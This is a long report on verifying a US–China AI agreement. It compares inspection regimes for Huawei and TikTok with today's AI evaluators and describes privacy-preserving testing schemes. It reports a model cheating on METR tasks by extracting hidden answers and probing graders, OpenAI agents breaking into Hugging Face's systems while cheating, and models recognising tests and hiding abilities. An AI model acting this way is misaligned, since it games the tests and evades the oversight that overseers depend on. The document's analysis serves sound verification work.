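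The board reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ, did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The code alone could not settle whether they were deliberate, because a spy who wants a way into a network has good reason to make it look like an ordinary programming mistake. The inspectors could show that the equipment was insecure, which mattered to British telephone companies whatever the cause. An AI inspector may have to make the harder judgement of whether a fault was deliberate, because a government might forgive accidental errors in a log but not forgery.

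### Is the inspected code the code that is installed?

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the ones and zeros that the equipment runs. The inspectors in Banbury read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had made in China. Huawei could have hidden a back door by leaving it out of the code it gave the inspectors and putting it in the code it compiled, and even the most skilled inspectors would not have found it.

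To check that the equipment runs the code they inspected, inspectors can compile that code independently and compare the result with the installed binary. The same source code and compiler should produce the same file, but a compiler may insert the date, or arrange instructions differently depending on the settings of the computer it runs on, so the files may differ even if nobody has tampered with the code. A difference of 40 bytes in 50 million may only record the time of compilation, or it may change an instruction so that the equipment accepts a secret password. The inspectors therefore have to explain every difference, however small.

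HCSEC first tried to reproduce a full Huawei product from source code in 2011. It failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British companies had bought. Huawei promised the rest in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it from 2017. The oversight board had therefore given its fullest assurance in 2016, before the inspectors could tell whether they were reading the right code. The board expressed more concern in later reports, partly because the inspectors had better access.

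Even with the full code, the inspectors could not immediately match it to Huawei's products, because Huawei compiled them on computers that still contained leftovers from earlier work and used outdated tools that could give different results each time. By early 2019 the inspectors had matched one product, but no British company could install that version because it did not work with the rest of their equipment. By the end of that year they had matched eight product builds. Huawei promised matching builds for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The board still doubted that the improvement would last, because Huawei was matching builds as a special project for Britain rather than as part of its normal work.

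In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, which made matching harder because the inspectors had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five belonged to a product line it sold worldwide, but the board had seen no evidence of this, so it could not rely on checks made in other countries.

A clean report is much stronger evidence if the inspectors have matched the code they read to the installed binary. Suppose a government sees a 20 per cent chance of a back door, and the inspectors would find a back door in the code they read 60 per cent of the time and never report one falsely. A clean report should lower the government's suspicion to 9 per cent if the code has been matched, but leave it at 20 per cent if the company can give the inspectors a different version.

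Even a perfect match between the two copies leaves some ways to cheat. Huawei was to supply the compiling tools as well as the source code, and a rigged compiler could have added the same hidden instructions to both copies. Someone could also change the equipment later through an update, or hide a back door in a chip. AI inspectors will likewise have to prove that the model they tested is the one in use.

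### How American sanctions weakened the British centre

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it. HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so the sanctions covered it too, and it had trouble buying and moving some of its testing equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the British government transferred the centre to a new company that was not on the list, though Huawei still owned it indirectly.

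The sanctions also changed what the centre had to inspect, because Huawei began replacing American components with others. The inspectors needed more time to examine the new hardware. After Washington tightened the rules in May 2020, British officials feared that they could no longer give enough assurance about some products. They advised telephone companies to stop buying them, and the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027.

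The centre itself kept working. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the Board praised the centre's expertise and Huawei's progress on several repairs, but found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products. It also complained that a contractual matter had limited the British side's freedom to choose which products to inspect, when the British side alone should have made that choice.

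American export controls could cause similar trouble for an AI inspectorate in China. Inspectors might be unable to import their test equipment, and Chinese developers might keep switching to chips that the inspectors had not yet learned to examine. An agreement would at least need to exempt the inspectors' equipment from the controls.

### TikTok's offer and the American refusal

TikTok, a video app then controlled by the Chinese company ByteDance, offered the United States a more ambitious arrangement in a draft agreement in August 2022. Oracle, an American software company, would store American users' data, inspect TikTok's source code, compile the app itself and send it to the app stores. This would have largely avoided Huawei's matching problem, because Oracle would have built the installed version from the code it had inspected.

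The government did not accept the draft, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned. When TikTok challenged the law in court, the Justice Department said that the source code had two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated it would take three years to review. To finish in that time, reviewers would have had to read about 1.8 million lines a day while TikTok's programmers kept changing the code.

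The estimate is a good argument against reading all the code before trusting the app, but inspectors rarely work that way. HCSEC used automated tools to scan whole products and studied the riskiest parts more closely. A more basic difficulty was that TikTok's recommendation system learned from data what to show each user, so even a careful reader of its source code might not have been able to tell whether someone had trained it to promote or suppress certain subjects. AI models present the same difficulty because their abilities lie mostly in their weights.

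Officials also doubted that they could monitor ByteDance's compliance, and did not trust the company to comply in good faith. TikTok replied that the government had stopped negotiating without explaining what was wrong with the draft agreement, and said it had already spent more than $2 billion on the plan. It also pointed out that the agreement would have let the government shut the app down in the United States if TikTok broke certain promises. The shutdown power addressed doubts about enforcement better than doubts about detection, since officials could use it only after noticing a breach.

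A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law in December 2024. It held that the government had considered the proposal seriously and that courts should not second-guess its judgement on such a matter of national security. The judges did not decide whether Oracle could have done the job. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the risk that China could obtain Americans' data.

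The two sides eventually settled on new owners. In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American data and the security of its app and recommendation system. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, each own 15 per cent, and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. The venture is to retrain the recommendation system on American users' data, and Oracle helps it review the source code.

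Oracle is now a less independent inspector than it would have been under the 2022 draft, because it owns part of the company whose code it reviews. It already had a financial interest in 2022, since TikTok was a large customer of its data centres, and in 2024 Oracle warned investors that losing this business could hurt its revenue. The American government may not mind Oracle's stake, because it wanted to keep ByteDance and China out, and the stake does not make Oracle more likely to help them. But a Chinese official who wanted to know how the venture treated China would have little reason to rely on Oracle's reviews.

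### Who paid, who chose and what refusal would cost

| Arrangement | Who paid the inspectors | Who chose them | Penalty behind access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB in China | The PCAOB, from fees on listed companies and brokers | The PCAOB, whose board members the SEC appoints | A trading ban, after a fixed number of years |
| Huawei centre | Huawei | Huawei at first; later GCHQ led senior appointments | Loss of British business, at the government's discretion |
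| Oracle under the 2022 draft | TikTok | TikTok and the US government, by agreement | A shutdown of the app in the United States |

Paying for the centre does not seem to have won Huawei lenient treatment. The centre's staff kept finding embarrassing flaws, and the board's Huawei members joined the others in approving the 2020 report. A company that pays its inspectors may have less influence over them if someone else controls their appointment and security clearance. Britain gave that control to its own intelligence agency, which would make the arrangement hard to copy between rival states.

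The centre normally told Huawei about a flaw at the same time as it told GCHQ and the telephone companies. If a flaw was serious enough to affect the whole country, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details so that British networks could protect themselves first, and it did so in 2019. But GCHQ also spies on foreign communications, and Huawei equipment was in use in about 140 countries. While Huawei did not know about a flaw, GCHQ could in principle have used it to break into networks in other countries. The board's reports do not suggest that GCHQ did this, but China had no way to check.

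China and its companies accepted partisan inspectors because the inspectors' governments controlled access to a valuable market. The inspectors' reports had to convince only one side. American investors could rely on the PCAOB, and British telephone companies on HCSEC, whether or not Beijing agreed with the findings. Under an AI agreement, both governments would have to believe the reports.

China would also find it hard to put the same pressure on American AI companies. The leading ones do not offer their chatbots in China, so Beijing could not threaten to exclude them from its market. To give China the terms that the PCAOB obtained in 2022, the United States would have to let Chinese officials choose which files to read at an American AI company, see them unredacted, and take copies home.

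## Today's AI evaluators: independence, skill and national ties

The leading American AI companies already let some outsiders test their models, on terms they negotiate themselves. These evaluators look for dangerous abilities and weak safety measures, not treaty violations, but an AI inspectorate would probably recruit from them.

### Who tests the most capable models

METR, an American nonprofit, measures how much AI systems can do without human help and reviews companies' own risk assessments. It accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies such as Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI give it free access to their models.

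In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they were using internally. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations outside human control, but could not have made them very robust. According to METR, the companies decided which confidential evidence it could publish but had no editorial control over the report.

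Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In December 2025, the safeguards of every system it had tested were still vulnerable in some way, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had grown from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

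The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access to new models (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). In August the White House said it would not publish its framework for vetting such models and would show it only to selected companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). A foreign government told that a model had passed would therefore not know what the test was.

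### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators used to receive a model after training had finished, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Apollo says the problem arose so early in development that nobody could have caught it by testing the final version.

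An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. In September Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, as did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

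The last exclusion could matter under a treaty that capped training runs. A common estimate of a run's size is

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Suppose an evaluator can confirm that a company trained a model on 20 trillion tokens. If the model has half a trillion weights, the run took about 6 × 10^25 operations, below the cap of 10^26 in the earlier example. If it has a trillion weights, the run took 1.2 × 10^26 and broke the cap. An evaluator who could not learn the model's size would have to rely on other evidence, such as records of chip use.

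Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing well.

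The fourth, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, and its reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, compares this to contract work. He welcomes all four choices but thinks OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how a company can limit the evidence in a report without changing the report's conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo cannot publish the information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so a Chinese reader would know that evidence was missing but could not judge its importance.

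A company that can block a report may gain less than it expects. In the earlier example, an inspector examined 1,000 cases and made 160 correct accusations and 40 false ones. Suppose companies had blocked half of the accusations but let every clean report appear. Of the 100 missing reports, 80 would have described real violations, so a government should treat a missing report as seriously as an accusation. A government can draw that inference only if outsiders know when to expect a report and reports are rarely late for other reasons. METR has asked developers for timely publication and openness about redactions, which would make a blocked report easier to notice.

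Financial ties are another reason to doubt evaluators' independence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But it pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, several evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR avoids this problem, but it would have much less to study if a company ended its access after a harsh report.

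### The auditors promised to the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

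Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government did not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. They also answer a narrower question than an arms inspector would, because a company's controls could work as intended while it trained a model larger than a treaty allowed.

Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and announced deadlines. The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes more of the statement, including that the companies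 would announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls by the end of December. The minimum standards for those controls are due on 31 January, so a company could hire its auditor a month before deciding what the auditor should check.

The officials belonged to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), and its declared purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI. The accord does not require companies to send him their auditors' reports, but a Chinese official would still have little reason to regard the auditors as neutral when the head of American intelligence oversees the arrangement.

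### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator can call its work an audit whether it read a company's summary or searched the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, the best existing practice as of January 2026, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and assess the risks of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

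Auditors at AAL-3 would take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet. The paper recommends that governments, companies and charities pay for research and trials to make both feasible.

Verification between rivals would need something close to AAL-4, because each government suspects the other of deception, but METR's access at Anthropic resembles AAL-2. Even a company's own staff may not know about a secret project, so an outsider with an employee's access could easily miss a forbidden training run in an undisclosed data centre.

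Several employees of METR and Apollo, which carry out this kind of assessment, co-wrote the paper. It proposes a check on such evaluators, a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It also proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse when the conditions behind them change. A treaty would need a similar rule, because a model can change within days of an inspection.

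### One model, three measurements

In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. From the results, METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the 50 per cent time horizon.

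Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use for marking. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
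|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | METR gives none |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, because the model did not do the task. But this can make a model look weaker than it is, since some of the cheating took considerable skill, and a model that cheated might also have been able to finish the task honestly. Counting cheating as success can make a model look stronger than it is. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

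If a treaty had banned the release of models with a time horizon above 50 hours, an American official could have cited 11.3 hours to argue that Sol complied, while a Chinese official could have cited 270 hours, from the same data, to argue that it didn't. Negotiators would therefore have to decide how to score cheating before anyone tested a model. They would also need longer tasks, because METR considers 270 hours far beyond what its tests can measure reliably.

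METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That may satisfy a reader who trusts OpenAI, but a rival government would want someone else to run those tests.

OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, which by informal agreement was only a check for confidential material. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

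### Models that recognise tests

A test can also give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested. An artificial task may contain clues, such as an invented company with no customers or a program that marks the answers. A model that detects these clues may behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, which reasoned about METR's test environment.

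METR could see this partly because OpenAI gave it the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. These notes are less useful if a developer has trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of them. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. A Chinese inspector would need evidence of that from OpenAI's training records, and an American inspector would need the same from a Chinese developer.

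A clean report can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. In the earlier example, inspectors who caught 80 per cent of violations could lower a government's suspicion from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If a model with a forbidden ability recognised the test and hid the ability 90 per cent of the time, the same inspectors would find it only 8 per cent of the time. A clean report would then lower suspicion only from 20 per cent to just over 19 per cent.

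METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators cannot determine whether this has happened by testing a model just before release, and need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Records of a model's ordinary work may help evaluators, because the model was not being tested at the time. Apollo plans to examine how models have behaved when used inside OpenAI. But records of internal use can reveal what a company is researching, and records of customer use contain customers' data, which Anthropic does not let even METR see.

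### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks. DeepSeek had published the weights of its models, so CAISI could run them on its own computers without the company's help.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's best model trailed the best American ones, especially in programming and cyber tasks. When testers used a common trick to bypass safety rules, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also counted how often each model repeated Chinese Communist Party claims that CAISI considered misleading.

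The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI. His department enforces the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China, and it wants American companies to win customers from Chinese ones. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but CAISI combined tests of security and political content, which made it easier for Beijing to dismiss both. Earlier that year, when other governments restricted DeepSeek on official devices, China's foreign ministry had complained that they were politicizing trade and technology.

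A further, technical objection is that testing a model's weights alone is a poor measure of how safe the model is as an online service, because the developer can add filters outside the weights that block dangerous requests and answers. Such a test is still a fair measure of what a criminal could do after downloading the model, so the right comparison depends on which risk the inspector has been asked to judge.

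Other testers can check CAISI's results because DeepSeek's weights are public. METR has tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese model family, and lists these tests as having "No company involvement". Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with the leading American models, whose weights are secret. American and Chinese evaluators could begin by separately testing the same Chinese model with public weights and comparing their results. Neither side would have to reveal a secret, and any disagreement would show where their methods differed.

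### Washington's block on British testers

Even close allies can lose access to American models. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first letting AISI test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chairman of a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to the model.

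Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain their newest models until American officials had tested them. "They're American companies", a senior official told Politico, and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. AISI had tested another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. That would fit the policy if American officials had examined Astra first, but whether they had is not publicly known.

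Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that the companies did not object to the White House's request. It also notes that Trump had said "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again receive models before release. He was confident that it could test the latest generation, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has presented his country as an honest broker in AI. Beijing could reasonably ask how useful a British inspector would be if Washington could block access to models at any time.

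Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai doubt that American companies can resist their government. They cite the Pentagon's decision in 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow the armed forces "any lawful use" of its models. A federal court blocked the decision, which suggests that American companies have more legal protection than the researchers imply. But a court can act only if a company challenges the government, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fought the request about Britain.

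### What Chinese regulators may inspect

Chinese officials have legal powers that American testers mostly lack. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public an AI service that could influence opinion. Regulators may inspect such services, and the company must then explain the source, size and labelling of its training data and how its algorithms work, and must give technical help. The officials must keep trade and state secrets confidential.

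The assessments focus on the content of a model's output, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. Under guidance issued in 2024, companies are to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and have people check the answers, at least 90 per cent of which must be acceptable. Prohibited content includes discrimination, false information and calls to overthrow the socialist system.

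The 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. A treaty on AI development would have to cover this kind of work. The government could still inspect a laboratory under other laws or tell it to cooperate, but it has not published any procedure for such inspections.

China has no single counterpart to AISI. Several universities, state institutes and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025, partly to represent the country in talks with foreign institutes. One member, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests models for severe risks but also develops models of its own. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization, publishes comparisons of Chinese and foreign models, mostly using access that any customer can buy.

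METR lists no evaluation in partnership with a Chinese developer, and no other foreign evaluator is publicly known to have standing access to one. Chinese law does not require companies to admit outsiders, and the secrecy laws that kept American inspectors away from audit papers could also cover an AI laboratory's records. Companies that publish their weights may see little need for outside testers, but the weights do not show how a developer trained a model or what it has kept private.

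METR also has ties to Western governments. It belongs to a consortium run by the Commerce Department's standards agency, works with AISI and gives technical help to the European Union's AI office. These ties improve its work in the West, but they would make it difficult for a Chinese company under American export controls to host its evaluators.

### Could any of them serve both governments?

METR comes closest to being independent of the companies, because it takes no fees and can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. An American organization would find it much harder to show Beijing that it is independent of the United States. Its staff are subject to American law, and a government request that they cannot disclose could affect their work even if their contract stayed the same.

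The evaluators have learned a lot about how tests fail, and METR was unusually frank in giving three figures for Sol. But nobody knows how often any evaluator would catch a developer that was trying to fool it. Unlike the chemists who analyse samples for the OPCW, AI evaluators have no public grades from regular blind tests.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that a company will give a small outside team access to its secrets when the company chose the team. It would probably refuse the same access to a team that Beijing had helped choose. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing some material only on site and with only a few members of an audit team. This may make a less trusted visitor tolerable, but someone both sides trust would still have to see the most sensitive records.

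None of these evaluators has a mandate from both governments, so neither government has to respond to their findings. China could dismiss even excellent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic as corporate publicity. It could also dismiss CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models because CAISI is part of the US government.

These evaluators would also be easy to remove in a crisis. The White House accord is voluntary, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lasts only four months and its agreement with Transluce only six weeks. Britain lost early access to new models even though relations between allies were calm, and ministers had to lobby to get it back.

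## Testing a secret model without giving it away

American officials could test DeepSeek's published models themselves, but no American company is likely to send its secret models to Beijing for testing. Several research groups are therefore working on ways to test a secret model and show both governments the result without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

### What each side has to hide

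A developer wants to protect its weights, its training methods and its records of how customers use the model. Those records may also contain state secrets. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. An inspector who read an army's requests to a model could learn what operation the army was planning.

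A developer who knew the test questions in advance could train its model to pass, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep at least part of their tests secret. Some tests must also stay secret because they contain dangerous information. To mark a model's answers about nuclear weapon design, the tester needs the correct answers, which no nuclear power would give to a company in a rival country.

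| What the inspector gets | What it can show | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Whether chips are probably training a model, running one or idle | How busy the site is, and possibly much more |
| Commitments to records | Later, that nobody has changed the records | The amount and timing of the work |
| Black-box access | Abilities that the tester thinks to ask about | The questions, to the developer; answers that could help train an imitation, to the tester |
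| White-box access | The model's size, its identity and some of its inner workings | The weights and the design |
| Training records and staff | How the developer made the model, and whether it trained the model to hide anything | Methods, research plans and data |

Even power readings can reveal a lot. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites experiments in which attackers recovered a model's design and weights from physical traces of a chip's work, such as its magnetic field. A host might insist on putting a power sensor behind an information barrier, like the ones engineers built for warheads.

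*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three difficulties in testing a rival's model: making sure it is the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and making the tests effective. If a tester sends questions over the internet, the company can connect her to a tamer model than the one it uses. If she has the weights on her own computer, she can check which model she is testing, but the company has given the model away.

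### The Oxford scheme

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues published a scheme from Oxford meant to avoid both problems. Suppose a Chinese company has a new model, and a treaty bars the release of any model that can shut down a power grid. American officials have a secret set of hacking problems that would show whether the company's model can do that.

Inspectors from both countries first examine the company's data centre, including its chips and wiring. They then monitor it continuously so that nobody can add a hidden cable or swap a machine.

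As the data centre runs, it produces cryptographic commitments to its code, weights and data. The Americans receive only these commitments. Each is made with a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, typically 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces it too. The hash therefore ties the company to one set of weights without revealing them. If a record is very short, such as "training" or "customer traffic", an inspector could identify it by hashing each possibility and comparing the results. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it.

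Some AI chips could already help make these commitments with their confidential-computing features, which let an outsider confirm what program a chip is running. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes extending this check to a whole data centre, with security cameras that outsiders could view. Alternatively, separate devices on the network cables could commit to all the traffic. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months to design and install, compared with several years for new chip features, though many questions about cost and scale remain. A data centre could use both methods, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the other.

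For the test, the company sends an encrypted copy of its model to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. The computers there decrypt the model and calculate its code again. If the code matches the earlier commitment, the company has sent the model it was using. The Americans send their hacking problems, also encrypted. The computers test the model on the problems and mark its answers, and both governments receive a result in an agreed form, such as pass or fail. The operators then delete the model and the problems.

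### Proving that the model is gone

A computer's own report that it has deleted a file is weak evidence. *Memory Wipes* (samdorey), a blog post from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a stronger method. The inspector sends the machine a short random number, which the machine must use to calculate enough numbers to fill its whole memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. If the machine answers correctly every time, it must have stored nearly all of the numbers, which leaves almost no room for a model.

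The approach comes from Bursuc and colleagues, and Amodo is testing it to check that a data centre is not holding undeclared work. It would also suit a neutral site. Amodo's engineers tried it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of its two gigabytes of memory, along with a disk. They also measured how fast AI hardware could do the required calculations, and estimate from those speeds that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, or about 24 hours with its disks.

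Part of the memory has to hold the program that does the wiping, so the method cannot clear it. The engineers think they can keep this part below about a gigabyte. That is tiny for one machine, but a thousand machines at a gigabyte each could together hold a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight. A wipe also can't show whether somebody copied the model elsewhere beforehand, so the site would still need guards and sealed wiring.

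### Who checks the test code?

At the neutral site, one side's program tests the other side's secret model. A dishonest American tester could write a program that appears to grade answers to hacking problems but copies part of the model's weights into the result. The two sides can limit the leak by keeping the result short. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 16 trillion bits. A pass or fail reveals at most one bit, and a score from 0 to 1,000 reveals about ten. But one bit could still matter if the program secretly checked whether the model knew about a particular Chinese submarine.

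Chinese experts would therefore want to read the test, but reading the questions would let the company prepare for them. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side review the other's code, and that researchers develop "meta-evaluations", ways to show that a private test does what its owner claims and nothing else. They concede that these may never be perfect. As a compromise, both sides could read the program that runs and marks the test, while only the questions stay secret. The neutral site could also run the American questions on several models with public weights. If the scores did not match the models' known hacking skills, the Chinese would have reason to object.

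The two sides would also have to trust the chips at the site. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip, and that techniques that might do so would destroy it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, describes a system intended to avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust. Several machines from different sources would repeat each calculation, and the system would cross-check their answers.

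Cankaya also would not let secret data leave the owner's site, even encrypted. The owner would instead put selected records into an isolated set of machines in its own building. A company might find this easier to accept than sending its model to a site it does not control. But the inspectors' equipment would then be on the inspected country's territory, so they would need to monitor it continuously to be sure nobody had altered it.

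### Models that use the internet

The neutral data centre has to be cut off from the outside world, because the model could leak through any connection. This makes it a poor place to test an AI agent that browses websites, sends messages and runs programs on other computers. The operators could replay web pages that the agent had read before, but they would have no recorded reply if it tried something new. They could also imitate part of the internet, but a model might detect that it was artificial, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with METR's test environment.

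Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still so young that many important properties may be impossible to verify, even with perfect security. Governments would also have to decide whether a given score meant that a model was safe to release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this as a separate problem that verification cannot solve.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

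A treaty might also limit the work done in a data centre, for example by capping training runs. Inspectors would then need to know whether the owner described its work truthfully. They can test this by recomputation, which means rerunning some of the recorded work and checking whether the result matches the record.

Suppose the owner divides its records into segments, each covering an hour's work on one group of chips, and gives the inspectors a commitment to each segment. The inspectors then choose some segments at random. For each one, the owner must supply the starting data and the declared program, and machines at a neutral or isolated site run the program again. If the owner had trained a forbidden model but declared the work as customer traffic, the declared program would not produce the recorded result.

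If the owner misdeclared a fraction p of the segments and the inspectors rerun k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For example, if 1 per cent of the segments were false, each rerun would have a 99 per cent chance of picking an accurate one. The chance that all 300 reruns did so would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1 per cent. The number of reruns needed is almost the same for a hundred thousand segments as for a hundred million, so the inspectors need to rerun only a tiny share of a large country's work.

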